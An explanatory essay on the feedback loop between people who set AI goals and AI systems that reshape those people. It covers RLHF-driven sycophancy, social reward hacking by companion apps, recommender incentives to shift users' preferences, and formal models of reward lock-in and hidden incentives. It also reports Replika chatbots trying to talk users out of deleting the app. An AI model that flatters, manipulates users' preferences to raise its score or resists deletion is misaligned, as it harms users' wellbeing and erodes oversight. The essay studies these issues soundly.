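# The feedback loop between people who set the goals of AI systems and AI systems that change people

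## How the feedback loop works

People set the goals of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as chatbots and recommendation feeds, by writing rules for them, rating their answers, clicking on some items and skipping others, and passing laws. The systems in turn affect what their users believe and want, how they write, and what they can still do unaided. Those users then set the goals of the next system. This is a feedback loop, a process whose output becomes its input.

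Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on human goals and values. Most work on alignment treats those goals as fixed while engineers adjust the system. If the feedback loop matters, the goals also change, partly because of the AI system itself.

Specification means any way people tell an AI system what to pursue. Influence means any change an AI system causes in a person's beliefs, preferences, values, habits or skills, whether intended or not. Preferences are what a person would choose, and values are the more lasting standards by which they judge choices. A video feed can change what someone chooses to watch tonight without changing what they think is worth watching, although years of using the feed might change that too.

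### One trip round the loop

For example, a man might ask a chatbot to review his job application letter. The app shows him two answers and a button for picking the better one. He picks the answer that praises the letter and fixes the commas over the one that points out that, in the second paragraph, he claims experience he does not have.

The company pools his choice with many others and trains a separate model to predict which answers people will prefer. That prediction becomes the reward function, the numerical score that the company trains the chatbot to maximise. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If enough people chose as he did, the new version of the chatbot gives more praise.

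After some months with the new version, he comes to expect praise in a helpful answer, and a plain list of faults, which he would have tolerated a year ago, now seems rude to him. The next time he compares two answers, he marks the plain one down more than he did before. The company then retrains the model on data collected since the previous release and partly shaped by it. The engineers can't tell from the new ratings that the man has changed, so the ratings look to them like clearer evidence of what people want.

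This example is an illustration, not a finding, but researchers have studied one part of it, called sycophancy. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, describe it as a by-product of training systems to maximise approval. The same loop can also benefit everyone. For example, a chatbot that consistently shows where its figures come from may make its users impatient with unsourced answers, and their ratings would then push the next version to cite more.

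### Routes in and routes out

Ratings are only one way people specify goals. *Position* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on alignment, separates explicit feedback from implicit feedback. Explicit feedback includes written principles, ratings and instructions in ordinary language. Implicit feedback is what developers infer from behaviour, such as the options a user discards. The difference matters for the loop because people who scroll past a video, unlike people who write a rule, usually don't know that they are setting a goal. *Position* also lists simulated feedback, where an AI model stands in for the human rater. Laws specify goals too, because legislators who forbid a kind of output tell developers what to aim for, though the paper's framework reasonably files regulation under society's reaction to AI.

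AI systems, in turn, change people most obviously through advice. People take advice more readily from someone they feel close to or resemble, according to studies that Kirk and colleagues cite, and they may also take it more readily from a chatbot that remembers them and matches their tone.

Ranking can change people without any conversation. A recommender system is software that picks and orders the posts in a feed, and people who make posts adjust to what gets seen. American politicians became less civil because uncivil posts drew more attention, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*.

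Character.AI, a platform for AI companions, reported in 2024 that it served 20,000 queries a second, which Kirk and colleagues estimate is a fifth of Google Search's volume. They worry that an AI system could use social cues to shape a user's preferences so that the system scores well on a short-term measure, such as conversation length, while harming the user's long-term well-being. They call this social reward hacking. They add that loneliness often comes before strong attachment to an AI companion. If the attachment then displaces relationships with other people, the user becomes lonelier and relies on the companion more, which is itself a small feedback loop.

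AI systems also change people through language, though less noticeably. An earlier version of the review *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which AI help changed how writers saw their work, how they went about it and how well they did. Those changes created new requirements for the next generation of writing assistants, so this example covers most of the loop.

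People may also lose skills through lack of practice. In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) imagines people "progressively enfeebled" as machines take over the running of civilisation, a picture he borrows from a 1909 story by E. M. Forster. He thinks this could happen even with well-designed machines, because exertion is tiring and people may prefer systems that are a little too helpful. This is a conjecture, but if he is right, it matters for the rest of the feedback loop, because people who can no longer do a task are badly placed to judge how well a machine does it.

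### Three scales

The loop runs at the scale of a single user, a whole user base, and a society with its institutions. At each larger scale, changes in people take longer to affect the goals they set for AI systems.

For one user, the delay can be minutes. One rating from our letter-writer barely changes a model that serves millions, but a chatbot with a memory can adapt to him without retraining, and he can adapt to it within the same conversation. Kirk and colleagues expect this version of the loop to strengthen as systems become more personal and do more tasks for the user.

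Across a user base, the loop mostly depends on the company gathering data and releasing a new version or ranking rule, which takes weeks or months. More people are also adapting at once. The Knight First Amendment Institute describes platforms as complex systems in which designers, users and content creators all respond to one another, and compares them to road traffic, where adding a road can slow everybody down. In such systems, results can emerge that nobody intended, and watching one user closely may reveal little about what the whole platform will do.

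At the scale of a society, the loop passes through schools, courts, newspapers and parliaments, and takes years. It also includes people who never used the system but live among those who did. A legislature may well regulate new products in response to habits that earlier ones created.

### Gain, delay and stability

Suppose an accident in training makes a chatbot ten points more flattering than usual, on some scale of flattery. Users come to like the flattery, and their ratings push the next version in the same direction. This is amplifying feedback. Whether the extra flattery fades or grows depends on the loop gain, which is the size of a small change after one trip around the loop divided by its size before. If the next version is five points above the usual level and the one after it two and a half, the gain is one half and the extra flattery fades. If the next version is twelve points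 above and the one after it more than fourteen, the gain is 1.2 and the extra flattery grows until something else stops it.

Users might instead get sick of the flattery and rate it down, which pushes the company to reduce it. Feedback that counteracts a change in this way is called damping. A thermostat uses damping to hold a room at one temperature, and people usually hope user complaints will work the same way. Damping can still go wrong if the correction is too strong or comes too late. A company that acts on old complaints may remove warmth that users no longer mind, get new complaints about coldness, and then make the system warmer again.

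In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) gave an example of the harm delay can cause. A bottle factory runs on a program that maximises production. The owner can switch the factory off at any time, but by the time he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier, the unsaleable bottles have bankrupted him.

A loop is stable if it settles at a fixed state after a disturbance, but that state can be a bad one. For example, a company and its customers could settle on a chatbot that flatters everyone and a public that likes being flattered. Small disturbances would then die away, even if they were improvements. If the company tried a franker version, users would rate it poorly, and the next round of training would remove the frankness. The extreme case is lock-in, where a belief or value becomes so dominant that contrary evidence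 no longer dislodges it. Steady ratings and contented users therefore don't show that a loop is healthy, because a loop stuck in a bad state can have them too.

### Correcting errors in both directions

In two-way error correction, people find and fix errors in AI systems, and AI systems find and fix errors in people's beliefs and judgements. For example, a lawyer might notice that a chatbot has invented a court case, and a chatbot might flag a decimal point that a nurse has put in the wrong place. In principle, these corrections improve both the AI systems and the people.

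Each side may also have passed its mistakes on to the other. If months of flattery have shaped what the letter-writer counts as a good answer, his approval is no longer evidence that the answers are good, and a chatbot that learned from his approval cannot correct him. The two will agree, but both may be wrong. Correcting their mistakes requires a check that neither side has shaped. For the letter, this might be whether employers invite him to interviews, or the opinion of a reader who has never used the chatbot. For the company, it might be a set of ratings from before the first release.

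Wiener saw that the power to correct is not enough without information. He compared the problem to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but he cannot sense their position, so he cannot stand up. A company with a working off switch but no independent measure of what its product does to people would be in a similar state. Shen and colleagues (2025) found that researchers use human participants to evaluate alignment much less often than they use fully automated measures. Automated measures are inexpensive and repeatable, but a measure that is itself an AI model trained on human approval may share the fault it should detect.

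This kind of independence is easier to get for facts than for values. People can check whether an interview happened, but no such event can settle whether a person was right to start caring less about privacy after years with an AI assistant. Philosophers disagree about whether her old or new preferences should count.

### Where the idea came from

Wiener's 1960 article is the usual starting point. It discusses machines like the draughts programs of the day, which could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and learning. Wiener argues that people might understand such a machine too late to matter, because it acts faster than they can follow. If people use a machine with which they "cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it", they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. In most of the article, only people set the purpose,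 and the danger is that they convey it badly or notice the problem too late. Wiener comes closest to describing the full loop when he supposes that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated his Roman master rather than obeyed him.

Kirk and colleagues credit the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman, among others, with the view that technology and society constantly shape each other. On that view, AI is a new example of an old pattern, and it would be surprising if it left people unchanged.

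Russell gave the loop its most quoted AI example in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A social media algorithm is designed to maximise clicks. It can get more clicks by learning what a user likes, or by changing the user so that his clicks become easier to predict. Russell claims that people with extreme political views are more predictable. An algorithm that learns from results will therefore learn to push people towards the extremes, even though nobody asked it to.

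In the internet forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated recommender would change users' preferences, but doubted that existing ones did. zdgroff reasoned that changing people is hard, and that an algorithm would probably gain far less from it than from serving their present tastes. A commenter suggested a simpler explanation, in which people click on extreme content, the algorithm shows them more of it, and they become more extreme as a result. Nobody in the discussion produced an experiment that could distinguish between the two accounts.

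A system's incentive to change its users depends heavily on how far ahead it is trained to optimise. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues argue that systems trained for long-run results have a direct incentive to shift users' preferences. A system trained only to get the next click gains nothing from making a user easier to predict next year. Russell's version is thus a claim about incentives, and in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he says only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation. The feedback loop does not depend on his being right, since the commenter's simpler account also describes an amplifying feedback loop.

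The phrase "bidirectional human-AI alignment" comes from Shen and colleagues. For the 2024 version of their review, they narrowed 34,213 publications to 411, nearly all from between January 2019 and January 2024, and had 13 researchers sort them. They concluded that researchers in the field mostly treat alignment as a static, one-way process, and proposed a framework in which aligning AI with humans and aligning humans with AI form a loop. By 2025 they defined "aligning humans with AI" as supporting human agency, so that people think critically about AI and work well with it. This definition is partly about what people ought to learn, whereas "influence" covers any effect AI has on them, welcome or not.

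These writers all argue, in different ways, against the assumption that human preferences lie outside the AI system. Kirk and colleagues describe these assumed preferences as "stable, predefined and exogenous", where exogenous means that the AI does not influence them. Under this assumption, engineers have to convey the goal to the machine and check whether the machine meets it. If the machine changes what people want, it interferes with conveying the goal, and if it changes how they perceive its behaviour, it interferes with the checking.

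Russell's remedy solves only part of the problem. He would have machines start out uncertain about what people prefer and learn it from how people behave, which makes the machines more willing to accept correction. That helps a great deal if the engineers would otherwise have specified the wrong goal. But the machine can alter that behaviour, and Russell concedes that it might gradually change a person's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. Preferences also change over a lifetime without the machine's influence. Russell asks whether the machine should then serve the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average of them, and leaves this as an open research problem.

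## Philosophical arguments about who should correct whom

Russell's question of whether a machine should serve the person of 2022 or the person of 2035 gets harder if the machine helped to turn one into the other. The problem comes from a short argument:

1. People should judge an AI system by human values.
2. The AI system changes those values.
3. So the standard by which people judge the system is partly a product of the system.

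Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, calls this performative target shift. His example is that people who constantly deal with AI systems may gradually become more willing to let machines act on their own. If they then approve of such machines, AI systems will have partly caused that approval.

A standard can still be useful when the thing being judged has influenced it. Parents shape the values by which their children later judge them, and many children still judge them harshly. The standard's usefulness depends on how strongly the influence pushes people towards approving of whatever influenced them. Suppose users initially want a chatbot to flatter them at level 0, and it flatters them at level 10. If using it moves their ideal to 5, they will still complain, and a company that acts on the complaints will reduce the flattery but stop too soon. If using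 it moves their ideal to 10, they will have no complaints for the company to act on.

The philosopher Jon Elster studied an older version of this worry in *Sour Grapes*. A fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour, so by its own preferences it loses nothing by going without them. Elster asks why anyone should measure justice by how well people's wants are satisfied "if people tend to adjust their aspirations to their possibilities". He argues that if people's preferences adapt without limit, anything we do will satisfy them, so we cannot use their satisfaction to decide what to do.

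Real people seem to fall short of that limit. Kirk and colleagues open their paper with a blogger who fell in love with a chatbot and later complained of having been "so easily emotionally hijacked". Though only one anecdote, it shows that a system can change someone without winning his approval. The standard is therefore fallible, and people need a way to decide which version of their values to trust when the versions conflict.

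### Earlier or later preferences

One option is to trust the preferences people had before the system reached them. *Parfit and the Russians* quotes a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) in which a man imposes this rule on himself. A young Russian with socialist ideals will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and to regard the man who asks as "his corrupted later self".

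He inherits, his ideals fade, and he asks his wife to let him change his mind. In the version told in Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016), she thinks that the man she made her promise to no longer exists, so nobody can release her from it. Parfit's *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) had already suggested that different views of personal identity support different moral claims, and this story is an example. Someone who thinks that the husband is the same man throughout will find it much easier to let him change his mind.

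Großmann gives a practical reason for fixing the standard in advance. Courts judge negligence by what a person could have known at the time. If developers and critics decide what an AI system was supposed to do only after seeing the results, they can call almost any harm "unintended".

Always deferring to people's earlier preferences leaves no room for moral learning. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, complains of "the dead hand of the past" because someone who had to stick to the best plan he could make at twenty could never act on a value he formed at thirty. Pettigrew (2017), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Blandine, who wanted for years to play in a band but now cares only about particle physics. If a band and a university both made her an offer, few people would send her to the band because she had wanted it for longer. The rule would be much worse for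 a whole society, since a machine that followed the public values of 1800 would have defended slavery. Ratings from before a chatbot's first release can therefore show that its users have changed, but not whether they have changed for the worse.

The opposite option is to ask people afterwards. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed such a test for nudges, which are changes in how someone presents a choice, such as listing healthy dishes first on a menu. A nudge passes if the people it affected would be glad of it on reflection. Companies that rely on customer satisfaction surveys use a cruder version of this test.

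Pettigrew's counterexample is a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make a happily childless person adopt a child. The new parent loves the child so much that he is glad when he learns what the government did. His approval means the nudge passes the test, even though the method was sinister. Anyone who can change what people value can win their approval in the same way.

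In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul explains why neither judge is good enough. Suppose all your friends have become vampires. They love it, and they tell you that a mere human can't understand what it is like. You can't know whether you would enjoy it, and you can't rely on them, because their preferences are now those of vampires. Becoming a vampire would change you epistemically, by teaching you something only the experience can teach, and personally, by changing your core preferences (these terms are from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*). Paul thinks real decisions such as having a first child have the same structure, and advises people to choose by whether they want to discover who they will become. This is reasonable advice for people who know they face such a choice, but someone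 who installs a writing assistant probably doesn't know that they might be facing one.

*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) uses two invented cases to show why asking people both before and after they change isn't enough, though it seems an obvious improvement. The numbers in the cases represent how much a person values each life.

| Case | When asked | Life without a child | Life as a parent |
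|---|---|---|---|
| Happy parent | Before adopting | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent | After adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent | Before adopting | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent | After adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers parenthood at both times, so a nudge towards adoption passes the test both times. Yet he ends up with a life he values at 12, when he could have kept one he valued at 120.

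Pettigrew proposes that a person should choose on behalf of all his selves, past, present and future, by taking a weighted average of what each values. If the present self gets three quarters of the weight and the future self one quarter, adopting scores 99 for the unhappy parent (three quarters of 128 plus one quarter of 12). This is less than 120, so the nudge is not justified. For the happy parent, adopting scores 38, which is more than 12, and Pettigrew accepts that the government may nudge him.

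The example of the happy parent is worrying when applied to AI. With these numbers, adopting is the better choice whenever the future self gets more than one thirtieth of the weight. Similarly, a system that made people delighted enough with how it had changed them would count as acceptable under almost any weighting. Pettigrew lets people ignore a self whose values they find morally abhorrent, but that exception would hardly cover a fondness for flattery. His method also needs a common scale for the two selves. In his 2017 draft he compares utility, the number that measures how much someone values an outcome, to temperature, which Celsius and Fahrenheit measure equally well with different numbers. Unless something fixes the scale, the 128 may be large only because the later self's utilities are measured on a different scale. Researchers have met the same choice between earlier and later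 preferences in formal models of AI.

### Reflection and the history of a preference

Perhaps the right standard is what a person would endorse after careful thought. This lets people learn, and it should exclude wants they would reject after examining them. Philosophers often explain this idea with second-order preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have, such as a smoker's wish that he didn't want a cigarette.

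Pettigrew replies that people's preferences and their preferences about those preferences often change together. Someone who adopts a child comes to prefer life with the child, and also to prefer being someone who prefers it. It is also unclear when a person must endorse a preference for a choice based on it to count as free. If endorsing it at the time is enough, an addict who is happy with his addiction is choosing freely, but if the endorsement must come beforehand, many contented parents did not choose freely.

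Idealising the reflection raises new disputes. Suppose a man pays £140 a month into his pension, and someone nudges him to pay £200. Whether he would approve with all his biases removed depends on whether caring less about his distant future is a bias, and economists and philosophers disagree about that. An AI system adds a further difficulty because people may use it to reflect. The woman who cares less about privacy after years with an AI assistant might well ask the same assistant whether she should worry about the change.

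The remaining option is to look at how the change came about. This works for the fox, whose opinion of the grapes came from their height, not their taste. Kirk and colleagues similarly define autonomy as making choices that are authentically one's own, rather than choices that someone else's agency brought about. They accept an AI system changing people's behaviour through sound arguments and relevant information, if the user wants that.

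People disagree about which processes are legitimate. Subliminal messages bother nearly everyone, while few people mind the order of dishes on a menu. Still, Pettigrew notes that some people would rather choose badly by themselves than choose well because of a nudge. His character Aneri considers joining the police, knowing that the job will probably make her value conformity more. Even if she joins freely, one can still wonder whether that value would be her own. Kirk and colleagues admit that legitimate change is hard to tell from undue influence in practice. Großmann makes the related objection that having AI follow principles from a fair process, instead of any fixed set of values, moves the problem from finding the right values to defining fairness.

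It does replace one problem with another, but the new one is probably easier. People who disagree about whether the childless person should have adopted can agree that nobody should have blackmailed him into it, even before they know how his life turns out. The other standards are still useful as warning signs. A large gap between what people wanted before and after using a system doesn't prove that anything went wrong, but it is a good reason to investigate how the change happened. But much of what a chatbot does to people (praising them, remembering them, being warm) lies between argument and blackmail, where people disagree most.

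### Technology has always changed values

Philosophers of technology already study how technologies change people's moral judgments. Peter-Paul Verbeek's best-known example is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy, which presents the fetus as a patient in its own right and gives parents decisions that earlier parents never faced. Tsjalling Swierstra uses the term "techno-moral change" for cases where a technology changes the moral standards people use to judge it. John Danaher and Henrik Skaug Sætra classified the ways this happens. A new device can change which options people have, what they expect from one another, or what they notice.

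The circular standard is older than AI, and it has not stopped people from arguing sensibly about ultrasound. AI deserves special worry only if it differs from earlier technologies in a way that makes the standard less reliable.

One difference between a scanner and a chatbot is personalisation. A scanner works the same way for every parent, so parents can compare their experiences and critics can argue about the same picture. A chatbot with a memory may influence two users in different ways, and neither sees what it tells the other.

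Developers also optimise the chatbot. If they train it on approval, its score rises when users come to approve of it, and training can favour whatever raises the score, including changes in the user. A scanner has no score that rises when parents come to approve of scanning. An accidental influence may push people's values in any direction, even against the technology, but optimising for approval tends to push them towards approving, which does the most damage to the standard. Some companies are fairly open about this aim. Kirk and colleagues quote the chief executive of Replika, which makes AI companions, asking how anyone could fail to love something "that never criticises you".

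Finally, developers regularly retrain the chatbot to suit attitudes that the last version produced, which hospitals do not do with their scanners.

Personalisation, optimisation and mutual influence all have precedents. A courtier tailored his flattery to one king, advertisers optimise their advertisements, and newspapers adjust to readers whose tastes they have helped to form. AI can combine all three for millions of people at once. How much it has actually changed anyone is a separate, empirical question, which Kirk and colleagues say has received surprisingly little study. Much of what researchers know about how people relate to computers comes from single-session experiments.

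Kirk and colleagues propose socioaffective alignment, which means aligning an AI system with human goals while taking into account how the system and the user's social and emotional life shape each other. They focus on conflicts within one person, while other researchers look at conflicts between groups. They ask whether an AI companion should please its user now or challenge him for the sake of who he might become. They also ask how his choices can remain his own when the system keeps shaping what he wants, and how much room it should leave for other people. They suggest judging the answers by three psychological needs: competence, autonomy and relatedness (the sense of belonging). For competence, they mention deliberately making AI help a little harder to get, so that people don't lose their skills.

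This has the advantage of giving people a standard that doesn't depend on what the user happens to want today. But the three needs can conflict, and a user may knowingly give up some competence for convenience, as many drivers did with map-reading. Someone then has to decide whether to overrule the user.

Attachment also affects who can correct whom. Safety researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can modify a system or shut it down without it resisting. Kirk and colleagues report that Replika's chatbots have tried to talk users out of deleting the app. Users have also grieved when companies changed or closed their AI companions, so resistance from users can make a system hard to switch off even when the system itself obeys.

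### When a person and an AI disagree

A disagreement between a person and an AI doesn't show which of them is wrong. Suppose a chatbot tells a woman that the ferry to her island runs on winter Sundays, and she says it doesn't. The harbour's timetable proves her right. Or suppose a man is sure his wages have kept up with prices over the past five years, and the chatbot says they have fallen behind. His payslips and the official price index prove the chatbot right. These checks work because neither side wrote the records.

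Sometimes the person and the AI are both wrong. Suppose a woman blames her constant tiredness on bad sleep, and a chatbot suggests low iron. A blood test then shows that she has enough iron but an underactive thyroid. If neither had thought of the thyroid, arguing would not have led them to it, and a rule such as "trust whoever is more confident" would have picked one of two wrong answers. In such cases, a check must be able to give an answer that neither of them proposed.

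A person and an AI system can also disagree without either being wrong. For example, a daughter wants her frail father to stay in his own house, and a chatbot recommends a care home. They may agree on how likely he is to fall and on the facts about the care home, and still disagree because the chatbot's advice puts safety first and she cares more about his independence. They can test for this by agreeing on the facts first. If they still disagree, the disagreement is about values, and a better estimate of the risk won't settle it. They could ask the father. If the daughter's priorities changed recently, it would also help to find out whether they changed through argument and experience or through months of an assistant telling her what she liked to hear.

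Disagreement can be useful even before anyone knows who is right. Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, calls the variety of human viewpoints "distributed error detection" because different people are sensitive to different problems. In the same controversy, one person may see a safety risk and another a threat to civil rights, and both concerns may be real. The theory doesn't guarantee that any given dispute contains a useful clue, but it suggests that people should worry when disagreement disappears.

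The feedback loop could make disagreement between users and AI systems disappear for bad reasons. Suppose independent checkers find 8 errors in every 100 of a chatbot's answers in January and 8 again in December. Users correctly dispute 6 of the 8 in January but only 2 in December. Complaints have fallen by two thirds even though the chatbot has not improved, because users have become worse at noticing errors or have stopped reporting them. Without the checkers, the company could easily mistake the fall in complaints for progress. Agreement among many users is also not independent evidence that a model is right if they all learned from that model.

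### Removing errors without knowing the right goal

People who can't agree on the right values might still agree on a way to get rid of bad results. The philosopher Karl Popper argued for this in politics in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). He preferred to ask how to arrange institutions so that bad rulers cannot do too much damage. He thought philosophers since Plato had gone wrong by asking who should rule, because any rulers may turn out to be fools. For Popper, the great merit of democracy is that citizens can remove a government without bloodshed, whether or not they chose well. He similarly favoured small reforms because, when one goes badly, people can usually see what caused the trouble and undo it.

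In *Lessons from the Invention of Law*, an essay that came out of a dialogue with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, Hanazawa argues that law has worked because people could change it, even though humanity has never agreed on what a good life is. Hanazawa concludes that people should worry less about giving AI the correct values and more about keeping the power to correct it. Hanazawa concedes that this is also a value judgement, but one that people with very different values can share, since liberals and religious conservatives alike lose the means to defend their position once nothing can change.

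Hanazawa goes too far in trying to do without any idea of error. He or she does not call the abolition of slavery a correction, and claims only that institutions kept changing. But institutions that drift wherever an AI system pushes public opinion also keep changing. To tell correction from drift, people must be able to recognise at least some results as bad. Popper thought that people agree about misery much more readily than about happiness, which gives his approach some agreed harms to start from. It is hard to convince people that hunger and injury aren't bad, but they may not recognise the harm in flattery or a slow loss of skill, because they may enjoy them.

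Popper's argument also reaches its limit here, because elections remove governments only when voters have come to dislike them. If a bad government can make voters like it, it will stay in power even if elections work perfectly. Hanazawa sees a similar danger in AI, which can filter the information people receive, select which objections deserve attention, assist judges and draft amendments. Earlier technologies took part in some of these stages, but AI can take part in all of them at once. People might then believe they are correcting the system when they have lost the ability to do so.

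Hanazawa argues that AI should be a witness and never the judge, but this isn't enough if the AI also chooses which evidence people see and drafts their decision. People also need at least one way of noticing errors that the AI can't influence. For example, a town that uses AI to sort and summarise residents' complaints could have a clerk read every hundredth letter before the AI sorts them. If a grievance keeps appearing in those letters but not in the summaries, the council will know that the summaries are faulty.

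## Formal models of AI that can change what people want

Anyone who trains an AI system to maximise a score has to decide whose preferences determine the score. If a person's preferences change, engineers must also choose between the earlier and later ones, and they can easily do so without noticing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model that makes this choice explicit.

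### A decision process with a changeable person in it

They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a machine that acts step by step. At each step the world is in some state s and the machine takes an action a. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and a reward function R gives the step a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total over the horizon, which is the number of steps that count:

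total = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

This works well for a chess program, because none of its moves can change what counts as winning.

A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) adds the person's state of mind, θ, which includes anything that affects how they rate the machine's behaviour, such as their preferences, beliefs and mood. The machine's actions can now change both s and θ, and each θ has its own reward function. The same person might therefore give the same action in the same situation a score of 10 in one state of mind and −100 in another.

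The total is then undefined until someone specifies which θ to use to score each step. A policy is optimal with respect to a particular θ if it has the highest expected total when every step is scored with that θ, even the steps at which the person is in a different state of mind. If a policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach, the designer can use it. Otherwise, the DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous, and someone has to make a value judgement about which policy is best because the mathematics doesn't determine it.

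### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob naturally dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can either show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which keeps him in his natural state or returns him to it. The payoffs for doing nothing come from a case in the paper's appendix that Carroll and colleagues describe as mathematically identical to Bob's.

| Action | Score from natural Bob | Score from influenced Bob |
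|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he becomes a believer, while Influenced Bob always wants to see it, even if he stops believing. No policy is optimal for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Under an objective called real-time reward, Bob scores each moment as he is at that moment. The first act of influence scores −100, because natural Bob is still the judge, and each later one scores +100. Over one step, influencing him earns −100 and leaving him alone earns 10. Over two steps the totals are 0 and 20, and over three they are 100 and 30. Influence is therefore optimal only from three steps on, and its lead then grows by 90 with each further step. (One appendix table wrongly lists it as optimal at every horizon.) Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning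 to maximise clicks come close to this objective, because each click comes from the user as he is when he clicks.

A defender of real-time reward could reply that, if the numbers are right, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. That assumes we can compare the scores of different selves and add them up. Natural Bob could score the first video at −10,000 to show how much he minded, but influenced Bob could then raise his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

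Another example in the appendix is more damaging to real-time reward. A person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Once influenced, she scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20, so she prefers inaction both before and after the influence. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15. Influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so real-time reward favours influence that she never wants. This influence is easier to defend if the scores measure happiness than if they are star ratings, in which case the system has gained by making her a more generous rater.

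An alternative is initial reward, which scores every step by the preferences the person had at the start. This protects natural Bob, who would score three steps of conspiracy theories at −300. But if the system first learns Bob's preferences when he is already a believer, the highest-scoring policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and to draw him back in if he drifts out of his beliefs. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They give the example of a therapy chatbot that learns a patient's preferences while he still endorses his unhealthy ways of thinking, and then encourages him to think that way. Relearning the preferences later may not help, since influenced Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

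An AI that maximizes initial reward can even move a person away from the preferences they started with. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it. Under initial reward, the assistant should still motivate him and keep him writing, even though the new Derek scores every step at −10.

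A deeper problem is that the same numbers can describe cases that people judge differently. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She scores the nudge at −100 while tired, but once she has energy she wants to be nudged. Many people who would protect Bob would nudge Diana, yet the two cases are mathematically identical, so any rule that uses only the mathematics must treat them alike. The model leaves out how each change came about, which is often what people care about when judging whether it was legitimate.

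### How far ahead the system plans

With a horizon of two steps, the system has no reason to influence Bob, because it doesn't have time to make up for the reward it would lose by doing so. A short horizon also rules out influence that takes longer than the horizon. Krueger, whose experiments are described below, and others have therefore suggested keeping systems myopic, so that they consider only the immediate result of each action.

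A theorem in the paper supports the worry about long horizons. It applies when a person has two possible states of mind, the change between them is permanent and the result of every action is certain. If the best average score per step is higher after the change than without it by some fixed margin, real-time reward favours influence whenever the horizon is long enough, because the system loses reward once to make the change and gains at every later step. Bob falls outside the theorem because he recovers when left alone, but in his case too, the later gains outweigh the initial loss over a long enough horizon.

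Short horizons also cause problems. A system that plans only one step ahead favors misleading headlines, because they get a click now and reduce the reader's trust in the site only later. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon might also let a system learn to make people addicted, which takes many steps.

The incentive to influence people can also appear only at intermediate horizons. In one constructed example, the system has this incentive at horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not at shorter or longer ones. An engineer who tested the system at 5 and 20 steps would find nothing wrong, and could then release it with a horizon of 10.

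Retraining can lengthen the horizon without anyone intending it. Suppose a video site picks each video by predicting how much longer the user will watch in that session, as YouTube did in 2016. The system chooses one video at a time, but its prediction includes the time the user will spend on later videos. When the company retrains the predictor on sessions that the last version produced, the new version learns which videos lead to long sessions. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, repeating this leads to the same policy as planning for the whole session. Real predictions are less accurate, and users and videos keep changing, so it is unclear how closely real sites approach that policy.

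### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, showed experimentally that changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would raise the system's score, and revealed if the system would learn that behaviour with enough training. A hidden incentive is present but not revealed.

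In their simplest test, a program predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best guess for both is zero. If it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. Ordinary training produced programs that guessed zero, because a higher guess only hurt the current score. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. Copies that guess high make their own later problems easier, so selection can favour them. Programs trained this way often failed the test by guessing high, although each prediction was scored as before.

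The researchers also simulated a news site, where recommenders that went through the same selection changed users' interests earlier, faster and by more. Because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations change users, it shows how training exploits that opportunity but doesn't measure how easily real readers change. A recommender can also improve its predictions by driving away the users who are hardest to predict. If a site lost its moderate readers this way, its average user would become more extreme even if nobody had changed their mind.

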